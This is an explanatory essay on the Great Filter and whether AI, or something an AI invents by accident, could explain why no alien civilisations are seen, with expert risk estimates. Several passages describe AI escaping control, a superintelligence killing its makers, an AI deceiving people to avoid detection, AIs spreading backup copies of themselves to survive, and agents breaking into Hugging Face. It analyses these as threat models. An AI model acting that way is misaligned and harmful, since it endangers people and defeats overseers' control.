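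It is much less clear whether to accept the assumption. *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed* argues that anyone who rejects it has to accept the doomsday argument and even stranger conclusions. The best-known objection to the assumption is Bostrom's story of a presumptuous philosopher. Physicists are about to run an experiment to decide between two theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. The philosopher tells them not to bother, because the theory with more observers is almost certainly true. Most people find his reasoning absurd, and the inference to a late filter has the same form.

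The self-indication assumption may not favour a late filter. *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* points out that a civilisation that survived and spread could run huge numbers of computer simulations of people like us. If the one planet in the early-filter case led to a million simulated planets at our stage, these would outnumber the 1,000 planets in the late-filter case, and the assumption would favour the early filter by about 1,000 to 1. Most of the observers counted would be simulated, so this reply depends on simulated people having experiences like ours, which nobody can currently establish.

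The self-indication assumption also conflicts with Sandberg and colleagues' conclusion. They explain the silence by the possibility that life is extremely rare, but the assumption counts heavily against any possibility with so few observers. The empty sky is therefore weak evidence of danger ahead for someone who rejects the assumption, and possibly overwhelming evidence for someone who accepts it. Someone who is unsure can get a rough estimate by averaging over both views. If they gave the assumption a 10 per cent chance of being right, and otherwise kept even odds, they would put the chance of a late filter at about 55 per cent. Philosophers also disagree about whether such averaging makes sense, but it seems more reasonable than relying entirely on a disputed principle.

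### Aliens beyond our view

Hanson later helped develop another explanation for the empty sky, in which expanding civilisations exist but are too far away for us to see. In *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) call these civilisations "grabby". A grabby civilisation spreads at a steady speed, visibly changes the space it controls, and prevents new civilisations like ours from appearing there.

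They believe in grabby aliens mainly because humans seem to have appeared surprisingly early. About 95 per cent of stars last longer than the Sun, and some last roughly 2,000 times as long. If intelligent life needs six hard steps, its chance of appearing on a planet rises with the sixth power of the time available, so a planet with ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most civilisations should therefore appear in the distant future, on planets around long-lived stars. If those planets stay habitable for more than a trillion years, humans are among the earliest 1 per cent.

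Grabby aliens could explain this because they set a deadline. Once they have filled the universe, no young civilisation can see an empty sky, so any that does must have appeared before then. We don't see them coming because they travel at more than half the speed of light. Aliens that started early enough for us to see them would, in most cases, have reached us already, and we would never have evolved. Hanson and colleagues estimate that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe, that roughly one arises per million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years.

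On this account, the filter is still enormous, but some civilisations have passed it. How much of it lies ahead depends on R, the unknown number of ordinary civilisations for each one that becomes grabby. A civilisation at our stage has a 1 in R chance of expanding. If R is 2.5, the middle answer in a Twitter poll by one of the researchers, humanity has a 40 per cent chance, and most of the filter is behind us. If R is a million, almost all civilisations that reach our stage fail to expand, or choose not to.

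The model doesn't give a value for R, but it shows what a successful search for aliens would imply. With the middle estimate of six hard steps, R would have to exceed 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in our galaxy. If such civilisations typically last a million years, R would have to exceed ten million for us to expect one to be active now. A radio message from a nearby star would therefore be much worse news than bacteria on Mars, because it would suggest that many species reach our stage and almost none get further.

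These results depend on assumptions disputed earlier. If Mills and colleagues are right that there were no hard steps, the chance of intelligent life rises much less steeply with time, and humans no longer look so early. Hanson and colleagues acknowledge that the self-indication assumption would favour high values of R, and so a late filter. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* notes that Hanson and colleagues' calculations implicitly use the self-sampling assumption instead. The model shows that the sky could look empty even if some civilisations expand, but we can't use it to judge whether we are likely to be one of the exceptions.

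### A danger without a name

A late filter means that civilisations like ours rarely spread through space. Even a convincing case for one would not identify the cause, and extinction is only one possibility. Nuclear war, ecological collapse and a dangerous experiment would all leave us with no sign of other civilisations, but so would a permanent ban on colonising space or the discovery that travel between stars is impossible. In those last two cases, humanity could live safely on Earth for millions of years.

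The argument makes some causes less plausible than others, because a late filter has to stop nearly every civilisation. Bostrom considers asteroids and supervolcanoes poor candidates, since some civilisations would escape them by luck. He thinks a better candidate would be a technology that almost every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always destroys its discoverers. Whether AI or one of its inventions fits this description is a separate question. The description also isn't evidence that such a technology exists, because it was drawn up to fit the absence of any sign of other civilisations.

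Hanson thought that knowing about a late filter might at least help humanity improve its chances. In 2012 the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out a difficulty with this hope, using an old story about a man who meets Death in Damascus. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because Death had already accounted for his escape and their appointment had always been in Aleppo.

A late filter would work in a similar way. Other civilisations presumably noticed their dangers too, and many would have worked out the Great Filter argument. If almost all of them failed anyway, any precaution that most of them took must almost always have failed. Suppose that one civilisation in a million gets past the filter and that half of them adopt a safety treaty. Even if every survivor had the treaty, only two in a million of the civilisations that adopted it would have survived, so adopting it ourselves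 could double our chances and still leave them close to zero.

This limit doesn't apply to a precaution that hardly anyone else has tried, because we can explain the silence without assuming that it failed elsewhere. Turchin and Yampolskiy therefore suggest, in *“Cheating Death in Damascus” Solution to the Fermi Paradox*, that humanity could choose its strategy at random, to avoid doing what everyone else did. But a strategy chosen at random is more likely to be unusual than to be good, and other civilisations could have had the same idea. Shulman's reasoning also applies only to someone who already believes in a severe late filter. Someone who thinks the silence more probably means that life is rare has no reason to assume that the treaty failed elsewhere, because there may have been no other civilisations to try it.

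## Could AI, or something AI invents, be the Great Filter?

AI is an obvious candidate for a late filter, since a species that builds radio telescopes will probably build computers too. Writers who name AI as the filter usually mean that it kills or replaces its makers. The accidental argument adds the possibility that an AI system still working for its makers invents something that ends their civilisation. Only the first ending would leave machines behind, so the two would look very different from a distance.

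### Two hundred years of radio

The radio astronomer Garrett (2024) makes the most detailed case for AI as the filter in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. He argues that AI matures much faster than space travel. Progress in AI depends mostly on computing power and data, while a self-sufficient settlement on another planet has to overcome limits on energy and materials, the harshness of space, and unsolved medical and political problems. He thinks superintelligence could arrive within a few decades and expects such a settlement to take many decades or even centuries. He assumes other species would reach the two in the same order.

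In the meantime a whole species shares one planet with its AI. Garrett describes an early danger and a later one. Rival groups might first hand weapons and split-second decisions to AI, and a conflict could then escalate into nuclear war although nobody had meant it to go so far. Later, a superintelligence might decide that its makers use too much energy and space, and kill them. A species on several planets could lose one and learn from the loss. If disaster nearly always comes before that stage, a civilisation uses radio for only 100 to 200 years. (Humanity has used it for about 130.)

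He then puts this lifetime, L, into the Drake equation. He takes 0.1 a year for the three astronomical factors combined and 0.1 for the three that cover life, intelligence and technology:

N ≈ 0.1 × 0.1 × L = 0.01 L

If civilisations use radio for only 100 to 200 years (L), the galaxy contains just one or two such civilisations at any time (N). Large telescopes see a tiny part of the sky at once, so they would probably miss them.

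The result depends mostly on the second 0.1, which Garrett calls highly optimistic. He notes that biologists suggest values many orders of magnitude smaller. The table shows how many civilisations his formula gives for different lifetimes, first with his 0.1 and then with one in a million.

| Average lifetime | N with his value (0.1) | N with one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 200 years | 2 | 0.00002 |
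| 10,000 years | 100 | 0.001 |
| 1 million years | 10,000 | 0.1 |

With the lower value, the galaxy would usually be empty even if civilisations lasted a million years, so AI wouldn't be needed to explain the silence. With the higher value, a lifetime of 10,000 years would still put our nearest neighbour a few thousand light-years away, much too far for us to pick up radio leakage like our own. So searches so far can't show whether civilisations last 200 years or 10,000. Garrett bases the short lifetime on his expectations about AI and rockets on Earth, and the silence is merely compatible with it. He also expects AI to be a key tool for reaching other planets, which could shorten the dangerous gap.

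### Fifty million failures

N is the number of civilisations that exist at one moment, but a filter has to account for all that have ever existed. Garrett's inputs imply that a new civilisation appears in the galaxy every hundred years, which gives 50 million over five billion years, about half the galaxy's age. For an even chance that none of them had spread through the galaxy, each one's chance of spreading could be no higher than about 1 in 70 million.

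Garrett makes this harder to believe by remarking that a machine civilisation would be "especially well-adapted to space exploration" and could spread throughout the galaxy even if the journeys took a very long time. If AI usually killed its makers and carried on, millions of machine civilisations would have had the chance to spread. Garrett treats the absence of any galaxy-wide civilisation as further support for a filter that strikes within a few centuries, but this follows only if the machines perish too. They might perish in the nuclear war he describes, but a superintelligence that got rid of its makers to save energy would survive them.

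### A second intelligent species

Bailey arrives at AI largely by elimination. He considers natural disasters too rare to be the filter and climate change too slow, since a species would have time to respond. Nuclear weapons are hard to make, and humanity has lived with them for decades. He thinks the filter would have to strike so quickly that an intelligent species had almost no time to react, and he sees AI as a poorly understood technology that could strike that quickly.

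In his view, advanced AI would amount to a second intelligent species on the same planet. The last time this happened, modern humans interbred with the Neanderthals, killed them and possibly ate them. Instrumental convergence would give the AI reasons to compete for resources even if it had no inborn urge to conquer.

The comparison weakens his conclusion, because the people who replaced the Neanderthals lived on in Europe and went on to settle almost the whole planet. Bailey does suggest that alien AI may be moving through the cosmos and destroying any biological rivals that reveal themselves, which could explain why we hear no radio signals. But such AI would have to cross the galaxy without any engineering that we could see, and it would have to have ignored Earth for the two billion years or more in which the atmosphere has shown signs of life. He acknowledges that there is no astrobiological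 evidence that AI is the filter.

### An AI that spread would be visible

Katja Grace stated the main objection in *SIA says AI is no big threat* (2010). She considers an AI that escapes human control and rearranges the reachable universe to suit its goals. If that happened here, our star system would have passed the entire Great Filter, whether or not the thing that spread was alive. If other civilisations had produced such AIs, our part of the universe would already look rearranged.

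Hanson made the same point, writing that the disaster ahead "can’t be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible" (quoted in Lewis, 2015, *Unfriendly AI cannot be the Great Filter*). Hanson and Anders Sandberg, who led the study of uncertainty in the Drake equation, both repeated the objection in June 2026.

It may also apply well beyond our galaxy. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a paper by the astronomer David Kipping. He thinks an old estimate that a civilisation could fill a galaxy within about 650,000 years still looks sound. He asks why self-copying machines haven't also crossed between galaxies, since a machine could survive the trip.

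Distance would explain why we haven't seen an expanding AI only if the AI were much further away or spreading much faster than in an example from a commenter on *The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard*. The commenter imagines an AI 100 million light-years away that has been spreading for a billion years at a tenth of the speed of light, and says it wouldn't have reached us yet. On those figures it would be arriving about now, and we would already have seen it coming. Light from its home takes only 100 million years to reach us, so astronomers would see that region as it was after 900 million years of expansion, when the AI had already spread 90 million light-years. The grabby aliens model does describe an expansion that distance could hide. The commenter prefers the explanation that intelligent life is extremely rare, which doesn't require any such expansion.

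Even if the objection is right and AI is not the Great Filter, AI could still be very dangerous. Lewis gives the example of a universe in which a planet has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing intelligent life, which then has a 1 in 10 chance of getting safely through the arrival of superintelligence. The sky would be empty because intelligent life almost never arises, but AI would still be a grave threat to any species that built it.

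### Two dangers that make each other less likely

If a spreading AI can't be the filter, then believing in one of these dangers should weaken belief in the other. As Lewis explains, someone confident that the filter lies ahead must think that most civilisations at our stage end without producing a spreading AI, so ours probably won't produce one either. Likewise, anyone confident that a spreading AI is coming should conclude that almost all of the filter is behind us. Grace notes that the self-indication assumption makes this effect much stronger, because it favours possibilities with many civilisations at our stage.

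In the June 2026 discussion, Sandberg cited *When two existential risks are better than one* (Miller, 2018), which models people who receive evidence for both dangers while knowing that they can face at most one. Surprisingly, the paper finds that humanity should possibly be more optimistic with convincing evidence for both than with convincing evidence for only one.

A made-up example shows how this could happen. Suppose a filter ahead and a spreading AI each have a 10 per cent chance of being our fate, and our method for judging such dangers is equally likely to be perfect or worthless. If it is perfect, an alarm sounds only for a real danger. If it is worthless, each alarm has a 50 per cent chance of sounding, whether or not the danger is real. When only the filter alarm sounds, the chance that we face one of the two dangers rises from 20 per cent to about 43 per cent. When both sound,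 the method must be worthless, since only one danger can be our fate, and the chance stays at 20 per cent.

Miller's result depends on danger from AI and a late filter excluding each other, as they do when the AI spreads visibly. If AI caused a catastrophe that left no visible trace, AI could itself be the filter, and evidence for a late filter would no longer count against danger from AI.

### Would the machines stay quiet?

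Several writers think AI might outlive its makers and still go unnoticed. If nearly all such AIs went unnoticed, an AI that replaced its makers could be the Great Filter after all.

Martin Rees and Mario Livio, writing in Scientific American, expect most intelligent aliens to be machines, because chemistry limits the size and power of organic brains but not of computers. They see no reason why such machines would have to be expansionist. The astrophysicist Sergey Popov, whose argument Universe Today describes, thinks a civilisation too complex for its members to manage will hand its big decisions to AI. He thinks a rational AI would then drop plans to settle the galaxy if the main reasons for them were prestige and romance.

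*The Dark Planet*, an online essay, suggests that a superintelligence might hide out of fear that older and stronger ones would attack anyone they noticed. It might even dismantle its makers' radio beacons. It could also lose interest in travel, because a journey between stars would seem intolerably slow to a mind that runs millions of times faster than ours.

Explanations like these have to hold for every AI, for as long as it lasts. Fear meets that requirement better than a lack of interest in travel does, because every AI could work out the same danger independently, whereas the lack of interest might be limited to some of them. But a frightened AI has a good reason to keep copies of itself around other stars, so that a single attack couldn't destroy them all.

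Sergey Ivliev makes a similar reply to Popov in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*. Even an AI with no interest in empires, he argues, should want backups. A probe weighing 10 kilograms and travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries about 12.5 gigawatt-hours of energy, roughly what sunlight delivers to a square kilometre of solar collector near Earth in nine hours. (Launching and braking would waste a good deal more, but an industry in space could easily afford it.) One probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough for all of the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light-years. He writes the condition for sending them as:

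pV > c

Here p is the chance per billion years that a local disaster destroys a civilisation that has no backups, V is the value the civilisation places on its survival and knowledge, and c is the cost of the probes. Because c is small, almost any civilisation that cares about surviving should send them. An AI that put no value on its long-term survival would not, but Ivliev's argument requires only that some civilisations care.

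If expansion usually looks like this, the main objection is somewhat weaker, because AIs could have replaced their makers in many places without visibly changing the sky. Ivliev instead infers that no old civilisation arose within reach of us, because he expects that its quiet probes would have reached the Solar System by now, and nobody has found one. He places the filter before a civilisation develops self-extending industry in space, which he guesses humanity could do in 50 to 200 years. The lack of known probes is weak evidence, because hardly anyone has looked for them and a dead object the size of a suitcase could lie unnoticed on an asteroid for a very long time.

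### Machines that stop with their makers

Machines might also fail to spread because they stop working. In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) believes that the filter is a falling birth rate. Women had 5.3 children on average in 1963 and 2.2 in 2023. In his model, if the figure settles at about 1.35, the world's population falls to 10 million around 2550 and to 10,000 around 3000. He expects the same of any species that develops medicine, contraception and a comfortable life. Machines would take over the work and keep life comfortable as the population shrank, removing one pressure that might have led people to have more children. He thinks these machines would remain tools without consciousness and would shut down after the last person died.

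Dougan also argues in the other direction, that machines will not become conscious because if they did, we would see them colonising the universe. But a machine wouldn't need consciousness to spread. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, whether or not they were conscious. We may also see no alien machines because no aliens existed to build them.

Low birth rates are also a doubtful filter, because a few communities that kept having large families would eventually make up most of the population. Hanson expects exceptions like this to defeat most explanations of this kind. A decline lasting centuries would also give a civilisation plenty of time to build machines that could look after themselves.

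But machines can depend on their makers. Today's AI needs people to run power stations, make chips and repair equipment. If everyone died this year, the data centres would probably shut down within days or weeks.

### An accident that ends both

The accidental argument bears on the Great Filter if an AI research system invents something that kills its makers before the machines can maintain themselves. The machines then stop, nothing spreads, and astronomers elsewhere see an ordinary lifeless planet. Grace's objection doesn't apply in this case, because no AI survives to be seen. Garrett seems to have something like this in mind when he writes of civilisations "unwittingly triggering calamitous events" that destroy both them and their machines.

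This makes a limited AI a better candidate for the filter than a superintelligence, which could probably run its own factories and launch its own rockets. A research system that excels at chemistry but needs a technician to replace a broken pump would not outlast its makers by much.

Such an accident could be the filter only if it stayed on one planet. An experiment that started a slow collapse of space would destroy neighbouring stars, and astronomers would see the damage. Self-copying machines could consume a planet unnoticed only if they could not leave it.

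The damage would also have to be permanent. A civilisation that recovered after 100,000 years would have lost almost no time compared with the age of the galaxy. So an invention could meet Bostrom's definition of devastation and still not explain why we see no signs of other civilisations.

Timing limits the possibilities further. The danger begins when AI research becomes able to produce the fatal invention, and ends when machines or settlers can survive without their home planet. If this period lasts 200 years and Garrett's inputs are right, the accident would need about a 9 per cent chance of happening each year to give even odds that all 50 million civilisations stay silent. If the period lasts only 50 years, the figure is about 30 per cent a year. Both risks are extraordinarily high. We have gone eighty years without a technological catastrophe, which is evidence against a general yearly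 risk above about 3.7 per cent, if we ignore selection effects. There is no comparable record for AI research with little supervision, because it has only just begun.

The required risk is much lower if few civilisations ever reached our stage. If only ten did, an annual risk of about 1.3 per cent for 200 years would give even odds that all of them failed. But in that case most of the filter must already be behind us, and the accident would destroy only the few civilisations that had got through.

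Settling other planets, Garrett's main remedy, would protect people better against this kind of accident than against a hostile superintelligence, which could follow the settlers to Mars. A poisoned ocean, for example, would stay on Earth. But the settlement would have to be self-sufficient to survive after the supply ships stopped.

### What ten silent civilisations would show

It would be a strange coincidence if many civilisations all had the same accident independently. In June 2026 Leech offered figures that show how strange, although he called them made up. He gave chances of 20, 5 and 2 per cent to three outcomes that would leave a civilisation silent, or 27 per cent in total. If ten civilisations each faced that risk independently, the chance that all ten fell silent would be:

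0.27¹⁰ ≈ 0.000002

If each of ten civilisations independently had a 27 per cent risk of being stopped by AI, the chance that all ten would be stopped is about 2 in a million. A 27 per cent risk is therefore far too low for AI to be the filter for even ten civilisations.

Leech also mentioned variation in risk, and its effect depends on what varies. Suppose first that the risk differs between civilisations, so that two of the ten face a 90 per cent risk and the other eight face 11.25 per cent. The average is still 27 per cent, but the chance that all ten fall silent drops to about 2 in 100 million, because the eight safer ones are very unlikely to all fall silent.

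Now suppose that all ten face the same risk and we don't know what it is. There is a 20 per cent chance that it is 90 per cent for everyone, and an 80 per cent chance that it is 11.25 per cent for everyone. The average is again 27 per cent, but the calculation becomes:

0.2 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.8 × 0.1125¹⁰ ≈ 0.07

The chance of complete silence is now about 7 per cent, more than 30,000 times as high as when the risks were independent. Nearly all of that chance comes from the possibility that civilisations face the same severe danger. Uncertainty about a shared danger makes universal failure much more plausible, although differences between civilisations make it less so.

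A fatal invention could be a shared danger of this kind, because physics and chemistry are the same everywhere. If Bostrom's urn contains a black ball that any systematic search would find early, every civilisation with automated research might draw it. Careless managers and rushed trials are less likely to be universal, although competition may be common among evolved species. Some hazards would also threaten more kinds of life than others. CFCs would threaten any life that relied on an ozone layer, and mirror bacteria might threaten any life built from molecules of one handedness, but the hypothetical hull coating that poisoned Earth's plankton might do nothing to an alien ocean.

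Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have made the same discovery, but they learned from the same human literature, so their agreement is weak evidence about what an alien AI would discover.

Even a shared risk of 90 per cent can't explain silence among very many civilisations. With a hundred civilisations instead of ten, the chance that all of them fell silent drops from 7 per cent to about 5 in a million. To be the filter in a crowded galaxy, an invention would have to destroy nearly every civilisation that developed it.

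We can use the same figures to work out how much the silence should worry us. If we knew that ten civilisations had reached our stage and all had fallen silent, we could be almost certain that the shared risk was 90 per cent, and that we faced it too. But nobody knows whether there were any others. Suppose we start with even odds between ten other civilisations and none. The sky would certainly be empty if there were none, but would have only a 7 per cent chance of being empty if there were ten. Seeing an empty sky therefore cuts the chance that the ten existed to about 6.5 per cent, and our own risk rises from 27 per cent to only about 31 per cent. Under the self-indication assumption, which would give the possibility of ten others eleven times as much weight at the start, our risk would rise to about 54 per cent. In both cases the increase applies to Leech's three outcomes together, and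 we can't tell from an empty sky which of them to fear.

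## Would such an accident end civilisation, and how likely do experts think it is?

An accidental invention could cause a large disaster, the collapse of civilisation or human extinction. Most of the probabilities that experts give in public are for extinction or something close to it, which would take far more than an accident that killed a hundred million people.

### From disaster to extinction

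ÓhÉigeartaigh's (2025) research review, *Extinction of the human species*, notes that one definition of a global catastrophe starts at 10 million deaths or $10 trillion of damage, and another at the death of a tenth of humanity. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

A disaster that ended civilisation would have to affect people in many countries before anyone stopped it. The 1918 influenza killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, but governments and economies survived.

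Civilisation would collapse only if the systems that supply food, water and power also failed and stayed broken. This could happen even if the hazard itself killed only a minority, because cities depend on constant deliveries and would soon become uninhabitable without them. How long the hazard lasts matters more than how many people it kills. One study estimates that epidemics killed 90 per cent of the indigenous population of the Americas after European colonists arrived. If a new hazard killed the same share of humanity today, about 830 million people would be left, roughly as many as lived in the middle of the eighteenth century. They could probably rebuild if the danger had passed, but perhaps not if it remained in the soil or the sea.

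The hypothetical cooling particle could plausibly cause a collapse. Research on nuclear winter gives a rough idea of the harm, because smoke from burning cities would also dim sunlight and ruin harvests. One team cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh estimates that more than five billion people, about 60 per cent of humanity, could die after a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Another team expects much less smoke and milder effects. The particle stays aloft for decades, longer than the years a nuclear winter would last. The hull coating seems less dangerous to civilisation, since people could still farm on land.

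Extinction is much harder to bring about. A hazard would have to kill nearly everyone in every environment where people live, including remote islands and polar stations, and leave any survivors unable to feed themselves or have children. People would also have to fail to find a defence in time. A hazard could also cause extinction by making people infertile, without killing anyone directly. Some researchers have linked falling fertility to certain common chemicals that interfere with hormones, but ÓhÉigeartaigh considers it premature to call these chemicals an extinction threat.

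### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

For RAND's 2025 study *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician tried to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, writes in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American that they asked only whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone, not whether it would try.

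They examined three threats:

- **Nuclear war.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would probably survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. The team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction by this route.
- **Engineered pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team thought someone could probably design a combination of pathogens with nearly 100 per cent lethality, but the AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. They could neither confirm nor rule out an extinction risk.
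- **Deliberate warming.** Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. A few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. The team called this a true extinction threat, but found it unclear how AI would be instrumental in it.

The survival figures for a pandemic make recovery look slightly easier than it would be. If a disease killed 99.99 per cent of people everywhere, a city of a million would have about 100 survivors, who would have to find one another and learn to grow food. Communities that avoided infection would have a much better chance.

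According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the RAND study at length, an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that objective, had access to key physical systems, could persuade or deceive people while avoiding detection, and could keep running without human maintainers. Vermeer writes that none of the team's scenarios "could happen by accident".

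### Nobody to finish the job

An accident lacks the aim that RAND considers essential, so nobody would hunt down survivors, but it could also happen without anyone planning or concealing anything. The table compares RAND's four requirements with what an accident would need instead.

| For a deliberate extinction | For an accidental one |
|---|---|
| An objective to kill everyone | A deadly property that nobody recognises |
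| Access to key physical systems | Owners who make and distribute the product themselves |
| The ability to deceive people and avoid detection | Harm that appears only after the product is widespread |
| The ability to continue without people | A hazard that lasts a long time or spreads by itself |

Access and concealment are smaller obstacles in an accident, because the owners believe the product is safe and have nothing to hide. RAND argues that nobody could make enough heat-trapping gas unintentionally, because the maker would have to hide the work from observers. But companies made CFCs, which trap heat, openly for decades, so makers don't always have to hide the work.

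The quantities still support RAND's conclusion about warming. At peak production, factories made roughly a million tonnes of CFCs a year. A few hundred million tonnes would have taken centuries to make, and chemists discovered the danger to the ozone layer long before production could have reached that total. A hidden hazard would have to work in much smaller amounts, or multiply, to do its damage before anyone noticed.

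The condition in the last row of the table is the hardest to meet. An accidental hazard has to reach isolated people without help, through the air, the oceans or the food chain. Mirror bacteria come closest among the known possibilities, because they might spread outdoors by themselves. A physics experiment that destroyed the planet would also leave no survivors, but evidence from cosmic rays indicates that this is extremely unlikely.

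An accident could also start a chain of disasters. A famine might lead to war, for example, and a smaller population would be more vulnerable to whatever came next. ÓhÉigeartaigh still considers extinction "a very high bar" for several threats combined. He cites an estimate, based on the long survival of humans and their ancestors, that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. Even if survivors faced 100 times that risk, their chance of extinction from natural disasters over the next thousand years would be at most about 11 per cent. A hazard that was still present, or leftover weapons, would probably be a greater danger to them.

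RAND's study is good evidence that accidents involving nuclear weapons or familiar gases would not kill everyone. It is much weaker evidence about undiscovered technologies, because the team could calculate only the effects of threats it knew about. An invention would need an unusual combination of properties to cause extinction by accident, but it could cause a collapse just by ruining several harvests.

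### What the probabilities refer to

Experts have published many estimates of the probability of disaster from AI, but they were answering different questions. In his 2020 book *The Precipice*, Toby Ord gave his own judgements of the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) quotes the wording of a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 1,321 of whom answered the question in the table below.

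Several individuals have also given estimates. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* reports a range, with no time limit, from Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. He discussed a ten-year figure on the BBC in September 2026, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* quotes a personal estimate posted that month by Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team that studies how to keep AI under control.

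Two recent group exercises covered smaller disasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives figures from an expert panel. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 risks over three rounds in late 2025.

| Source and date | What the figure refers to | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from unaligned AI within a century | 1 in 10 |
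| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics within a century | 1 in 30 |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Hinton, reported by Axios | Catastrophe from AI, with no time limit given | 10–20% |
| Hinton, September 2026 | AI killing all humans within a decade | 10% is "not an unreasonable estimate" |
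| Hubinger, September 2026 | AI killing all humans within a decade | More than 10% |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe | 0.3% by 2030, 2% by 2050 |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, late 2025 | Catastrophic harm by 2030, for each of 18 risks | More than 10% |

The last two rows use very different definitions of catastrophe, which may explain why they seem to contradict each other. According to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article, the Forecasting Research Institute asked in late spring about AI causing the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population, or about 830 million people. This is apparently the question behind the panel's figures. The 272 experts could count a million deaths or $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $100 billion of damage in 2005.

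Estimates can also change meaning as people repeat them. The Forecasting Research Institute describes a 25 per cent estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as the chance of human extinction. But Axios reports his range of 10 to 25 per cent as the chance of "a catastrophic outcome", which could be much less severe.

The wording of a question affects the answers too. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey in which researchers predicted when machines would be able to do nearly all human work. Two phrasings of the question gave median dates more than 69 years apart. Answers also depend on who is asked. Before a Harvard event on AI risk, attendees answered a question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their average estimate was 50.5 per cent, about three times the researchers' average, though they had chosen to attend an event on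 the subject and the question was worded slightly differently.

Hinton himself told CNN that anyone who gives such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". ÓhÉigeartaigh agrees that Ord's figures involve some guesswork, and notes that critics think Ord's estimate for engineered pandemics is too high. These judgements show how worried informed people are, but there is no record of past extinctions to check them against.

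### The missing estimate

None of these figures is for accidental invention alone. Ord's largest estimate concerns AI that isn't aligned with human values, but the system in the hull-coating example may have done exactly what its owners wanted. Hinton's and Hubinger's figures cover all the ways AI might kill everyone. The 272 experts rated "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons & cyberattacks", among other risks, and an accidental invention could fall under more than one of these categories or none.

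*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports a newer survey, which asked 241 language models to estimate the probability of that risk and choose the most likely of four main causes, including loss of control. The models learned from human writing about AI risk, so their answers are not independent evidence. Their choice of main cause also doesn't give a probability for an accidental invention.

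The nearest published estimate comes from *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), which asked participants at a conference in Oxford about the single biggest nanotechnology accident before 2100. Their median answers were a 5 per cent chance that it would kill at least a million people, 1 per cent for at least a billion, and 0.5 per cent for extinction. They considered nanotechnology weapons ten times as likely as an accident to cause extinction, at 5 per cent.

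This was an informal survey about one technology, with no suggestion that AI would invent it. Sandberg and Bostrom left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, and advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt". The survey is also eighteen years old, so it cannot be used as an expert estimate of the risk from an AI accident.

*The Precipice* gives another rough comparison, a 1 in 30 chance of existential catastrophe from unforeseen dangers that humans create. That category would include a black ball, but also deliberate attacks and technologies that AI had no part in inventing. ÓhÉigeartaigh thinks technologies that have not yet been developed may be the greatest direct risk of extinction, but he does not estimate how much of that risk is accidental. No published figure, including Hinton's 10 to 20 per cent, is therefore an estimate of the probability that an AI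 system will invent something catastrophic by accident.

Assessments of present systems leave a similar gap. They address the risk of a machine takeover, but an AI system could design a dangerous product while remaining entirely under its owners' control. According to Axios, the early 2026 report by Bengio and colleagues found that today's systems cannot cause humanity to lose control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published in August, repeated this judgement but noted growing evidence of the abilities that loss of control would require. Hubinger also says the risk from current models is low.

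### Is intelligence the same as power?

Many sceptics doubt that an AI could use its intelligence to cause physical destruction. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning who also has a doctorate in microbiology, compares building a deadly virus to building with Lego without instructions. The sequence, temperature and order of assembly all have to be right, and one misplaced piece can ruin it. He argues that if this were easy, drug design would be easy too.

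Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project replies that a much smarter AI could trick a person into doing the work, since scientists already ask AI which experiments to run. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, suggests it could use an automated laboratory. Both replies assume an AI far more capable than today's, and laboratory work would still slow it down. David Krueger's argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) depends less on this assumption. He points out that as AI automates the economy, people are handing it more and more decisions and the power that comes with them.

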